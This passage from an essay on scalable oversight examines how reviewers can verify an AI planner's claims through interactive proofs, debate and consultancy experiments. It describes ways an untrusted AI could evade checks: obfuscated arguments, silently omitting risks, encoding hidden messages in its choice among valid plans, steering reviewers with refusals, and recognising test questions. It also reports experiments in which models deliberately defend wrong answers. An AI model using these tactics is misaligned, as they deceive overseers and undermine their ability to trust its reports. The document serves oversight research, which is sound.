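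The honest side also has a long argument, a proof that the primality test works. The dishonest debater can say that this proof must contain a mistake, but that it doesn't know where. The two situations look nearly the same to the judge, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could probably tell the two apart in this particular case, because a proof is easier to check for errors than a number is to factor. They found the problem harder to dismiss in the physics questions that they were studying, for all of which they could construct dishonest arguments of this type. Their recipe doesn't require the debater to know where the flaw is:

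1. The debater starts with the claim it has to defend, for example that a job will finish by June.
2. It picks a supporting statement that is probably true if the claim is true, and has about an even chance of being true if the claim is false. ("The foundations will be ready by February" might do.)
3. It argues that this statement is true and implies the claim.
4. It then defends the supporting statement in the same way, and so on.

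At each step, the debater has about an even chance of reaching a statement that happens to be true and that it can defend honestly. The chance of ten false statements in a row is about 1 in 1,000. If the June claim is false, the mistake lies in the link between the last false statement and the first true one, and the debater doesn't need to know which link that is.

Questioning a single planner runs into the same difficulty. Cross-examination works on a planner that knows which of its statements is false and has to hide it. A planner that doesn't know where its argument fails will answer every question consistently, and may believe most of its answers. The reviewer can then only check steps at random, which is enough if the argument is short or if it would take many flaws to make the conclusion wrong, as with the robust plans that a reviewer can spot-check. Barnes and Christiano believe that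 many important decisions have no arguments of either kind.

The result that debate can settle every claim in PSPACE assumes an honest system with enough computing power to find any flaw. If the systems are limited to polynomial time, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in MA, the class of claims with a short written certificate that a verifier can check with the help of coin tosses. Debate then no longer lets the judge settle claims beyond those that such certificates can establish.

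### A model with two sources of judgment

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post connected with the work of Brown-Cohen and his co-authors, states the problem more formally using two oracles, one for human judgment and one for the AI system's learned judgment. Each answers a question with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The AI oracle can answer every question the human oracle can, plus some that people can't. Any single answer from the AI oracle has a longer justification that people could follow.

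Suppose a plan rests on 1,000 judgments by the AI oracle, and justifying each in human terms takes 1,000 steps. Writing out every justification would take a million steps. In a debate with two levels, the first system lists the 1,000 judgments, the second disputes one, and the first writes out the 1,000 steps behind it. The systems write about 2,000 steps, and the judge checks one.

This fails if the first system gives definite answers where its own oracle returns "I don't know". It might answer 1,000 such questions and get exactly one wrong. The second system has the same oracle, so it can't identify which answer to challenge. It would have to check all the justifications, which would again take the million steps.

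The post suggests that the second system could set a trap. In the factoring example, the second system multiplies two secret primes and asks a fresh copy of the first system, which hasn't seen the debate, where the factors of the product lie. If the copy confidently gives a wrong answer, the second system can prove the answer is wrong because it chose the primes. The trap requires a way to produce questions that have a known answer and look exactly like the real ones.

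Such questions aren't always available. The post gives a counterexample based on cryptographic hash functions, where finding one puzzle together with its solution is hard. A copy that can recognise a trap could also answer "I don't know". In the discussion below the post, the authors write that they don't know how to make this protocol work, because they can't yet define precisely when two questions are similarly difficult.

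A reviewer with good records can try something similar on a single planner. Suppose the reviewer has soil reports from 59 past sites that the planner has never seen. They describe each site as it looked before work began and ask, in a new conversation each time, whether the ground will be firm enough in March. If the planner's true error rate on such sites were 5% or more, it would get all 59 right less than 5% of the time. A perfect score is therefore decent evidence for the planner's judgment, although it doesn't explain how the planner reached its answers.

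As in the post, the evidence carries over to the new site only if the planner can't tell the test from the real review. A planner that recognises old sites could answer the test questions correctly and lie about the new site. The 59 sites also have to resemble the new one.

### Asking for estimates instead of flaws

The most developed reply is *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), in which the second system no longer has to find the flaw. The first system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the second, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If the prover doesn't know which of its statements is false, it can't tell which estimates to challenge.

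The paper proves that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as its opponent, even if the prover hides the flaw. An honest prover can always win too, but only if it can find a stable breakdown of its claim, in which small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't change the conclusion.

Suppose a plan needs all 100 of its parts to work, and all of them will. An estimator that gives each part a 99% chance of working is nearly right about every part. But if the parts are independent, these estimates imply that the whole plan works with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the estimator wrongly concludes that the plan will probably fail. This argument is unstable because small errors in the estimates reverse its conclusion. If the plan needed only 60 of the 100 parts, the argument would be stable, because the same estimates would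 make success almost certain.

For some true claims, every breakdown that the prover can efficiently find is unstable. The protocol can't confirm these claims because it can't tell them apart from false ones with an unstable argument. The paper therefore solves the problem of accepting obfuscated falsehoods, but the protocol also turns down some truths. A month before the paper appeared, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from UK AISI's alignment team, had listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate would need before it could support a claim that an AI system is safe.

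Both the traps and the estimates also rely on a second system of similar ability. A reviewer with only one planner can't use either, but can ask it for a different plan. If the planner predicts soft ground in March but can't show why, it could propose a schedule that works on soft or firm ground, for instance by hiring lighter machinery for that month. The reviewer can check that schedule without relying on the prediction, and compare its extra cost with the risk of trusting a judgment that nobody can explain.

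## What an accepted claim leaves unsaid about the plan

A schedule that works on both soft and firm ground is easier to check than a prediction about the ground, but the check covers only the risks written into the claim. An interactive proof settles one fixed statement, which must be true or false before the reviewer asks the first question. The reviewer must also have the full statement by then, because the last step of the sumcheck protocol is to evaluate the formula.

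### A fourth uncertainty

Suppose the planner has proved that the construction plan fails in exactly five of its eight scenarios, but the city is going to close the road to the site in the week the steel is due. The plan will then fail in all eight. The formula has variables for the two suppliers and the permit but none for the road, so the planner's answers were still correct, the reviewer's own value for g(10, 7, 5) still matched, and the reviewer was right to accept the claim.

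If x₄ is 1 when the road is closed, the full failure condition is g + x₄ − gx₄. It gives 13 failures in 16 scenarios: the old five with the road open, and all eight with it closed. If a planner claimed five failures under this formula, the protocol would catch the false claim at least 95% of the time. Repeating the protocol ten times with the old formula brings the chance of accepting a false count below one in a quadrillion, but still doesn't account for road closures.

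Soundness limits the chance that a false claim is accepted, but it doesn't constrain which claim the planner states. A planner that knows about the road can offer the three-variable formula, which leaves the road out, and still answer every question honestly.

### Writing down what the reviewer wants

Programmers who prove their software correct have the same problem, because a proof shows only that the program meets its specification (the formal statement of what the program should do). In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The researchers tested each specification on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong answers, including cases that contestants had designed to break one another's programs.

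The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 77.8% of the problems, other frontier models on 51.1% to 57.8%, and open-source models on about a quarter or less. Newer models may do better. Some specifications were too weak, so a proof could certify a wrong program. For example, one accepted any position where a number occurs in a list, when the problem asked for the first. Others were too strong and rejected correct answers. Specifications that passed a few tests often failed when tested further, and a language model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

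Contest problems state which inputs are valid and come with hundreds of tests. Construction plans have neither advantage, so I expect specifications for them to be worse, though nobody seems to have measured this.

Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. In one of his examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required everything in the result to appear in both lists, without repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. Similarly, a plan with no deliveries satisfies "every delivery in the plan arrives on time".

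An automated check found the gap in that specification by altering correct outputs and seeing whether the specification still accepted them. A reviewer could do the same with an old plan that worked, by breaking it in ten known ways and counting how many broken versions pass. This only finds gaps that resemble the breakages the reviewer thought of.

### Models of the world, and how far ahead they look

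A specification can match exactly what the reviewer wants and still rest on a wrong model of the world. In 2017 researchers published the KRACK attacks on WPA2, the protocol that protected most Wi-Fi networks. Others had already proved that its opening handshake and its encryption were each secure, but nobody had proved the combination secure. The protocol's description runs to more than 3,000 pages, and *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later presented the first model of it detailed enough to detect the attacks. The earlier proofs were correct, but they covered a simpler protocol than the one in people's routers.

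A blog post from April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib on large numbers of odd inputs. The tests found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was a way to make the program stop working, which no specification had ruled out. The other was in the C++ code that runs every program written in Lean, the proof language. The proofs assume that this code is correct.

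These gaps were accidental, but in plan review the planner often knows more about the world than the reviewer and may also supply the model, a complication Wäldchen lists. A reviewer who accepts the planner's list of uncertainties, rules for what follows from what, and cost figures can verify only that the plan works under the planner's model.

The claim also covers the plan only up to some date. "The job finishes by 30 June" may be true of a plan that spends the whole maintenance budget to meet that date. Extending the formula from one month to twelve is hard because the reviewer would need to know how the site, the suppliers and the prices behave for eleven more months. The extra computation is manageable, since the proof grows only roughly in proportion to the period covered.

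### Questions without an answer

An interactive proof needs a claim that is true or false whoever is asking. "Is this plan acceptable?" may not have a true answer, since two sensible reviewers can know every fact and still disagree about how much noise the neighbours should put up with. Somebody has to replace it with a precise question, such as "does the noise stay below 70 decibels after 8 p.m.?", and the proof does not justify that choice.

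Other questions are precise, but no program can always answer them. For example, a plan might include a software agent that places orders indefinitely, and the reviewer might want to know whether it will ever order more than £10,000 of steel at once. For any program that places no orders, we could build an agent that runs the program and, if it stops, orders £20,000 of steel at once. This agent breaks the limit if and only if the program stops. A method that always answered the reviewer's question would therefore tell us whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this. Questioning a single prover doesn't help, because this lets the reviewer verify only answers to problems in PSPACE, and a computer can solve all of those given enough time.

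In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a proponent of provably safe systems replies that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because people can design systems to be verifiable. Here the reviewer could route the agent's orders through an account with a £10,000 limit, and the claim would follow without any analysis of the agent. Another commenter accepts that such proofs can show that two motors never run in opposite directions, but finds the more sweeping proposals wildly unrealistic. I think the sceptic is right about proving that a plan is acceptable, because a system that blocked unacceptable plans would need the missing definition of "acceptable", while a spending limit is easy to build in.

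### Many plans fit the same specification

Even a good specification usually allows more than one plan. If ten jobs can go in any order, 3,628,800 schedules satisfy it. The planner could encode any four-letter word in the order it picks, or favour one contractor fifty times in a row, and every proof would still be valid. Soundness concerns whether a plan meets the specification, not why the planner chose it.

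*Unexploitable search*, a post from UK AISI's alignment team, treats this as a safety problem in its own right. An AI system could choose solutions that are correct but make a later attack possible or carry a hidden message to another system.

One remedy is to make only one answer acceptable, so that an untrusted AI system cannot choose among valid ones. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a forum post, proposes asking the system for the shortest valid answer and, if several are equally short, for the first of those in alphabetical order.

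Suppose jobs A, B and C each go on the day shift (0) or the night shift (1), A conflicts with B, and B conflicts with C. The valid schedules are 010 and 101.

1. The reviewer asks whether any valid schedule starts with 0. The planner shows 010.
2. The reviewer asks whether any starts with 00. The planner says no, and has to prove it, since a single example can't.
3. The second digit must therefore be 1. The planner has already shown that 010 is valid, and no valid schedule comes earlier, so the answer is 010.

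With 40 jobs, the planner would have to show that none of up to a trillion earlier schedules is valid. The sumcheck protocol can prove this by showing that the number of valid earlier schedules is 0. Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden note in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2017) that this approach works for every problem in NP, but takes many rounds and a very powerful prover. They also show that if a fixed number of rounds were enough to hold the prover to a single solution for the hardest NP problems, the polynomial-time hierarchy would collapse to its third level. A short interview therefore probably can't enforce the rule in general.

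### When the first plan is cheap to check

For some problems, a tie-breaking rule can leave only one plan. Suppose a site needs 100 tonnes of steel, and suppliers A, B and C each charge £900 a tonne and can deliver up to 60 tonnes. Every way of splitting the order costs £90,000, but a rule to buy as much as possible from A, then from B, allows only one split, 60 tonnes from A and 40 from B.

To check the proposed split, the reviewer pretends that A charges a penny less per tonne and B a hundredth of a penny less. The split now costs £89,999.396. Any other split buys less from A or something from C, and so costs more. *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden, 2019) uses this kind of small adjustment for linear programming, which covers problems with proportional costs and limits. The planner also sends a set of prices that proves no cheaper solution exists.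 For a problem with *d* variables and limits, the reviewer's work grows like *d*², compared with about *d*^2.37 for solving it. At *d* = 1,000, checking takes roughly 13 times less work than solving, ignoring constant factors.

In one case, the whole purpose is to remove choice. A central authority that picks the public numbers for an encryption system could choose ones with a secret weakness. Requiring it to prove that its numbers are the ones a given rule selects prevents this.

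The rule has drawbacks unrelated to computing. The first valid plan isn't necessarily the best one unless the order reflects everything the reviewer cares about. A planner with a sound hunch about soft ground in March can't act on it. If the specification has a gap, the shortest valid plan is likely to be one that the gap wrongly allows, such as the plan with no deliveries. Whoever numbers the suppliers decides which one counts as first, so the reviewer should shuffle the list with dice once the planner can no longer change the specification.

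The planner can still refuse to answer. Over 20 requests, it can choose from more than a million patterns of answers and refusals, and could use them to steer the reviewer towards certain questions. The forum post calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. It suggests switching to another system if one seems to be withholding answers, deciding in advance which question follows each outcome, and always waiting a fixed time so that delays convey no information.

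### Leaving the choice to chance

*Unexploitable search* instead tries to make the choice random. The obvious method is to draw a random rule that sorts plans into bins and accept only plans from one bin. With 1,024 bins, the planner has to try about 1,000 valid job orders to find an acceptable one, and it can still choose among about 3,500 of the 3.6 million. Removing the freedom in a long program or plan could take 2^1000 bins, and no planner could try enough plans to find one in the accepted bin.

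The post therefore proposes a game between two AI systems, Alice and Bob. Bob secretly chooses a test for "evil" plans, and Alice writes a plan. Bob wins if her plan fails the test and he can write a similar plan that scores as well and passes. With unlimited computing power, Alice's best strategy is to pick evenly at random among all the high-scoring plans. If every bad plan has a good one close by with a similar score, at least half of her plans will be good.

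One half isn't much. A commenter also objects that the game might push a well-meaning Alice towards bad plans, because Bob can just as easily label the good ones "evil". A team member replies that spreading Alice's choices would at least make it hard for her to pursue the same hidden aim across many tasks. The post reports no experiments.

### Convinced without a reason

A reviewer can also be right to accept a claim without learning anything about why it is true. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier could have produced everything they see without the prover's help. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published one in 1986 that a planner could use to show it has assigned 40 jobs to three shifts without a conflict.

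The planner replaces the three shift names with three colours, in random order, and puts each job's colour in a sealed envelope. The reviewer names two conflicting jobs, and the planner opens those two envelopes. The colours must differ. Then the planner shuffles the colours and seals new envelopes. If there are 100 conflicting pairs and no valid schedule exists, each round catches the planner at least once in 100 tries, so 1,000 rounds leave a chance of about one in 23,000 that it gets away with it. All the reviewer has seen is 1,000 pairs of different colours, which they could have drawn themselves. (In practice the envelopes are cryptographic commitments.)

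The reviewer can now be confident that a valid schedule exists without knowing who works nights. If their signature is supposed to mean that they understood the schedule, the proof isn't enough for them to sign.

Ordinary interactive proofs hide less, but few of their answers help a person understand the plan. In the construction job, a manager could use the first answer, X + 2, because it gives the number of failures when supplier A is on time and when it is late. The later answers are about impossible scenarios, so a reviewer who wants to understand the plan should also ask about real ones.

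### Keeping the evidence secret when a person has to judge it

Sometimes the reviewer isn't supposed to see the reasons. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, published on 2 October 2026, describes an AI system that drafts a fitness assessment from an employee's medical records. The employer needs to know whether the employee is fit to work at heights but shouldn't see the records, and the conclusion depends on a physician's judgment of them. In a second example, a company wants to prove that a new drug molecule passes laboratory tests without revealing the molecule's structure.

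The paper proves that no general method exists for such claims, even if the verifier can work for as long as the original computation took. Suppose a table has one row per possible molecule and one column per test, and the company claims that some molecule passes every test. A cheat could pick a molecule at random, pretend that it passed, and otherwise follow the honest procedure. The verifier can detect this only by testing that molecule, which requires knowing which one it is. Any procedure that catches the cheat must therefore also reveal which molecule an honest company found.

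A debate doesn't help, because if both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it. If only one knows it, the opponent and the judge together are in the same position as a single verifier.

The paper's solution is to have the source sign its answers. The physician digitally signs each answer to the system's questions. The system then proves, in zero knowledge, that it holds a set of signed answers that lead to "fit to work at heights". The employer checks this proof quickly, without contacting the physician. Unlike the protocols of Chen and colleagues, this method works even when a single wrong answer would change the conclusion, so it would also cover the construction plan that a single refused permit can stop.

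The physician has to answer every question the computation generates, though. If a plan rests on 1,000 judgments at ten minutes each, answering them still takes about 167 hours, and everyone must trust the physician to sign only genuine answers. In plan review, the safety officer who signed the answers one at a time would then have the understanding, while the manager who approves the plan would have a proof without knowing the reasons behind the plan. Whether that counts as informed approval depends on whether the officer saw enough of the plan to object to it as a whole.

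### Carlson's case for proving AI safe

*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) proposes interactive proofs as the fundamental method for proving that AI systems are safe. A weak verifier can reduce its chance of being fooled to 2^−100, whatever methods the prover uses. Humans could therefore check the first generally capable system, which could check its more powerful successor, and so on. Carlson says each proof needs a property to prove, a representation of that property, a proof method that fits the representation, and a suitable source of random numbers.

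One proposed representation gives each basic principle and each rule of inference its own prime number. If "get the owner's consent" is 2, "pay the agreed price" is 3, and the rule that combines them is 5, then a purchase with consent and payment is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. Behaviour that shares no factor with these primes, such as 77, is off limits. The verifier picks behaviours at random and asks the system how they follow from the principles. The verifier would need the complete factorisation, since 14 = 2 × 7 includes the prime for consent but also 7, which represents no principle or rule.

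Another proposal compares a system's control program with an approved copy by evaluating both as polynomials at a random point. For programs of certain simple forms, this almost always exposes a difference, even one that affects only a single case. A match shows that the program is the approved one, but not whether approving it was a mistake.

Carlson suggests that a product with a failure rate of 2^−100 would be insurable, but that figure covers only the verifier's random draws. An insurer would care much more about the chance that the list of principles leaves something out, and nobody can calculate that chance.

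Carlson acknowledges that the field has no precise definition of safety and that nobody can yet state ethical principles precisely enough to serve as axioms. Behaviour that doesn't follow from the principles isn't necessarily wrong, since the principles may not cover it. As a fallback, Carlson suggests testing systems against published lists of dangerous scenarios, which would lower the risk without proving safety. He concludes that the methods are "necessary but not sufficient".

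The paper offers a candidate definition, that all transactions should be voluntary and free of fraud. I doubt this avoids the problem. The planner that left the road out of its formula made no false statement, and someone would have to specify, in a formula, whether that omission was fraud.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) starts from the opposite assumption, that for many tasks it is impractical or impossible to write a specification that ordinary verification tools could use.

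### Asking what is missing

The reviewer can ask, "What else could stop the steel from arriving?" That might bring up the road right away. The reviewer can then phone the city to check, add x₄ to the formula, and run the proof again with one more round.

There is some evidence that asking questions helps people catch omissions. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which writes several candidate programs for a request, finds inputs for which they give different results, and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share who judged AI-written code correctly rose from 40% to 84%. A planner could do the same with several drafts of the failure condition. The three-variable and four-variable versions give different results when the road is closed and everything else goes well, so the planner would ask the reviewer about that case. This works only if at least one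 draft mentions the road and the planner cooperates.

No theorem covers a planner that leaves out a risk. "Nothing else could go wrong" isn't a claim about any formula the reviewer holds, so the reviewer has nothing to evaluate at the end and no list of unlisted risks to sample at random. The reviewer can check an answer like "the road will be closed", but "nothing else" contradicts none of the planner's other answers, so a planner that always gives that answer when asked about further risks will never fail a check.

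A second list of risks, made independently, gives the reviewer a rough estimate of how many risks neither list names. Suppose the planner names 20 risks, an experienced foreman names 15 without seeing the planner's list, and 12 appear on both. The planner found 12 of the foreman's 15 risks, or 80%. If the planner found about the same share of all risks, there are about 25 in total. The two lists contain 23 different risks, so about two are probably missing from both. The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent and that no risk is much harder to think of than the others. A planner can also spoil the estimate by leaving out only the risks that the foreman would never think of.

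## Experiments with people and models questioning an AI system

Only experiments can show how often a real reviewer misreads an answer or believes a false one. Researchers have run several in which a weaker judge questions a stronger adviser. Most of these experiments mainly tested debate between two advisers and used the single adviser as a baseline.

An early study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), found that people who answered test questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than either the chatbot alone or people working without it. The chatbot made mistakes but wasn't trying to mislead anyone, so a reviewer who distrusts the planner needs evidence from a harder test.

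### Advisers who argue for the wrong answer half the time

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced an experiment called consultancy. The judge gets a question about a science-fiction story they haven't read, with two possible answers. A consultant who has read the story argues for one of the answers, which is wrong in half of the sessions. The judge can ask questions for as long as they like. Each reply can run to 1,500 characters, including up to 500 characters of quotations that the judge knows are genuine. The judge then says how likely each answer is. Nineteen people, most of them student debaters, played both roles.

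| Adviser | Sessions | Judge chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| One human consultant | 96 | 74% |
| One GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% |
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% |
| Two GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% |

A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge in 40% of their sessions. If half the sessions were honest, judges must have believed honest consultants about 88% of the time. GPT-4, a 2023 model, deceived the judge much less often, in 13% of its dishonest sessions. Judges also disbelieved it in 26% of the sessions in which it argued for the right answer.

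On average, questioning GPT-4 met the textbook thresholds for an interactive proof, which are at least 2/3 for completeness and at most 1/3 for soundness error. But soundness has to hold against every prover, and the rate of false acceptance tripled when a better liar replaced GPT-4.

The judges were also too confident. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. With human consultants they averaged −1.24, worse than the −1 they would have scored by answering 50% at the start and stopping. Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who is right 74% of the time scores about −0.83 on average by always reporting 74%, but −1.18 by always reporting 95%.

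Michael and colleagues read the human consultancies in which the judge chose wrongly and found that in 52% of them the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The judge could trust each quotation, but couldn't tell whether another passage contradicted the consultant's answer. The claim that nothing in the story contradicts an answer has the same form as the claim that a plan never fails.

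Letting the judge ask for random passages wouldn't have helped much. Human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average. If a single sentence settles the question, random passages of that total length would include it about one time in 17. The sumcheck protocol can't help either, because nobody has a formula for whether a story supports an answer.

### Who asks the questions

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a consultancy experiment on the same kind of question with GPT-4-Turbo, also an old model by now. For each argument, the model wrote 16 drafts and a second model picked the most persuasive. Twenty-one judges gave 953 judgements on 47 questions.

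| Help available to the judge | Human judges right | GPT-4-Turbo as judge right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant, three rounds | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters, three rounds | 88% | 76% |

People gained 18 percentage points from a consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time. This doesn't show that their questions caused the gain, because they would have learned something from the consultant's quotations even without asking any.

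The experiment had a "static" and an "interactive" version of consultancy. In the interactive version, the human judge questioned the consultant. In the static version, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions, and the human judge read the finished transcript and decided. Both versions therefore included questioning, and the comparison tests only whether it matters who asks the questions. Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions when they analysed how much judges varied, and in debate the two versions had identical accuracy. With roughly 240 judgements per version, though, the study would probably have missed a difference of less than about ten points.

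The judges' mistakes followed the pattern of the earlier experiment. In 74% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge could not extract key evidence from the consultant. In 14%, the judge went along with a consultant who offered no plausible evidence.

Two of the tests with GPT-4-Turbo as judge are relevant to the theory, and one of them varied the form of the consultant's answers. The judge did much better when the consultant could send only checked quotations than when it could mix them with arguments, and did worst when it could send only arguments. A consultant defending a wrong answer used free prose to explain the quotations away. This supports the advice to keep a planner's answers short and checkable.

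The other test repeated the verdict several times and took the majority, as a verifier in an interactive proof can. This raised the model judge's accuracy by about four points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. Pooling different people's verdicts raised accuracy by up to ten points, probably because people make different mistakes while one model repeats its own.

Accuracy also fell as the consultants became more persuasive. Picking the best of more drafts helped wrong consultants more than right ones. The soundness of an interactive proof doesn't depend on the prover's ability, so this is the clearest sign that consultancy, as people have tested it, is not an interactive proof.

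### Advisers that choose their own answer

A real planner proposes the plan it prefers, rather than being assigned a wrong one half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) includes a setup closer to this, called open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. The adviser was equally convincing to the language models acting as judges whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one.

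If a judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, acceptance is no evidence that an answer is right. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time and the judge always agrees after questioning it. The judge is also right 80% of the time, but would have been without asking any questions. A study that reports only the judge's accuracy can therefore make useless questioning look good. To see whether the questioning helped, readers need the judge's acceptance rates for right answers and for wrong answers.

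The same paper found that debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, but called consultancy a weak baseline because half of the advisers argue for a wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that others have also criticised this baseline, and describes a stronger one, double consultancy, which gives the judge a separate case for each answer.

### Newer studies with human judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) repeated the comparison on factual claims about COVID-19. People with mainstream or sceptical views completed 448 consultancies and 448 debates. Judges in both groups were more accurate with debate. When mainstream judges were wrong and stayed wrong, their confidence rose by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate. Unlike most people asked about an obscure science-fiction story, these judges already had opinions on the subject, as most reviewers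 of real plans do.

No experiment seems to have tested a 2026 model as a consultant to human judges. Accuracy would probably be lower than the 78% reported in 2024, because judges do worse with a consultant as it gets more persuasive, and AI systems are now more persuasive than professional canvassers. Better training for judges could raise accuracy.

### The same adviser with and without questions

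For plan review, the most useful experiment would give all judges the same adviser and evidence but let only some of them ask questions. None of these studies ran this experiment with people.

In the nearest experiment, Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to six with a model as judge. Accuracy in consultancy rose with more rounds, and consultants defending wrong answers became less persuasive. But each extra round also added up to 300 words of argument and new quotations, so the judge may have gained from the questions or simply from having more to read.

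The format of a fixed text can matter as much as whether the reader can ask about it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people looking for mistakes in a model's reasoning found the exact wrong step 85.2% of the time when the reasoning appeared as an interactive graph, and 66.1% of the time when it appeared as ordinary text. The interaction was with a display of an explanation. The 19-point gap is about the size of the whole benefit that judges got from a consultant in 2024, so an experiment on questioning has to keep the format the same.

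Zhang and colleagues propose a suitable design, with three groups of reviewers who get the same claims, records, tools and total time:

1. One group checks the whole claim in one go.
2. One group makes small checks using a fixed, indexed set of evidence.
3. One group makes the same small checks, but has to ask for each piece of evidence.

Comparing the first two groups shows the benefit of smaller checks, and comparing the last two shows the added benefit of questioning. The total time includes the time a reviewer spends choosing questions, so the comparison doesn't unfairly favor questioning.

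If questions raised accuracy from 78% to 85%, the study would need about 480 reviews per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Three groups would need 1,440 reviews, or 480 hours at 20 minutes each. This is feasible, since the human judges in the 2024 study spent over a thousand hours.

### Models in both roles

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) reports simulations with no human participants, in which language models act as both prover and verifier. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate statements. The verifier, usually a smaller model, accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the statement it finds weakest. If challenged, the prover may defend the statement or change its answer. An answer counts as accepted only if the prover never changed it.

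The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a harder collection from many fields. The simulations used 513 multiple-choice questions from HLE. Zhang and colleagues later split the results by whether the prover's first answer was right, and this split gives the closest thing to a measurement of soundness and completeness.

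| Prover and verifier | Test | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
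| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA, Haiku accepted right answers more than four times as often as wrong ones. On the harder test, it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, though the difference could be chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenges claims it vaguely recognises and accepts those it can't evaluate. A plan reviewer would make the same mistake by querying the budget, which they understand, and passing the soil calculations, which they don't.

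These figures are averages over a test, so they don't limit the chance of wrongly accepting any single claim. With an average of 15%, a second review would help if every wrong answer had a 15% chance of being accepted, but would change nothing if Haiku always accepted the same one in seven. The truth probably lies between the two, but the simulations ran each question only once, so they can't show where.

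### Does the questioning add anything?

These simulations do include a baseline without questions. It puts the same question to the prover eight times, separately, and accepts the answer only if all eight agree. With Sonnet 4.6 as prover on GPQA, the percentages that Sedoc and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of questions out of 198:

| Method | Accepted | Right | Wrong | Model calls per question |
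|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate answers must agree | 142 | 130 | 12 | 8 |
| Haiku may accept without a challenge | 152 | 128 | 24 | about 3 |
| Haiku must make at least one challenge | 129 | 116 | 13 | about 6 |
| Sonnet plays both roles in one reply | 124 | 104 | 20 | 1 |

Requiring Haiku to ask at least one question removed 11 wrong answers and 12 right ones from the accepted set, which is the trade-off in the theory of error-prone reviewers.

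Asking the same question eight times did slightly better than the forced challenge but cost somewhat more. The two methods catch partly different mistakes, so a reviewer could use both. Of the 142 answers on which all eight attempts agreed, Haiku accepted 107, and 96% of those were right, compared with 77% of the other 35.

Zhang and colleagues count 108 accepted answers for this pair of models on GPQA, compared with 152 or 129 here, so small differences between methods mean little.

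In one case, a more persistent verifier accepted more correct answers. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as prover, the small Flash-Lite model asked few questions and accepted 57% of the answers. GPT-5.5-pro exchanged about 14 rounds per question, could restart a failed review up to five times, and accepted 75%. For both verifiers, 97.3% of the accepted answers were right. The longer procedure used about 29 model calls per question instead of four, and the restarts could account for some of the higher acceptance rate.

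### Deliberately wrong answers

In these simulations the prover normally defends the answer it chose as best. To test a dishonest prover, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to all 198 GPQA questions and told it to defend a wrong option for each. The verifier, Haiku, wasn't told this and accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%). In a second test they also told Sonnet that its verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted 18 (9.1%), a difference that could easily be chance.

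Those rates are lower than the 15% of honest mistakes that Haiku accepted (7 of 47), though the sample is too small to be sure of the gap. The difference may arise because honest mistakes fall on the hardest questions, where the wrong answer looks right to both models, while the deliberate lies covered the whole test, including questions whose wrong options are easy to refute. This explanation fits the problem of obfuscated arguments.

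The tests covered only two instructions to one model. The low rates show that this verifier isn't easily fooled by a model simply told to lie, but a prover trained against Haiku for thousands of rounds might do much better.

### Training a model to be a good prover

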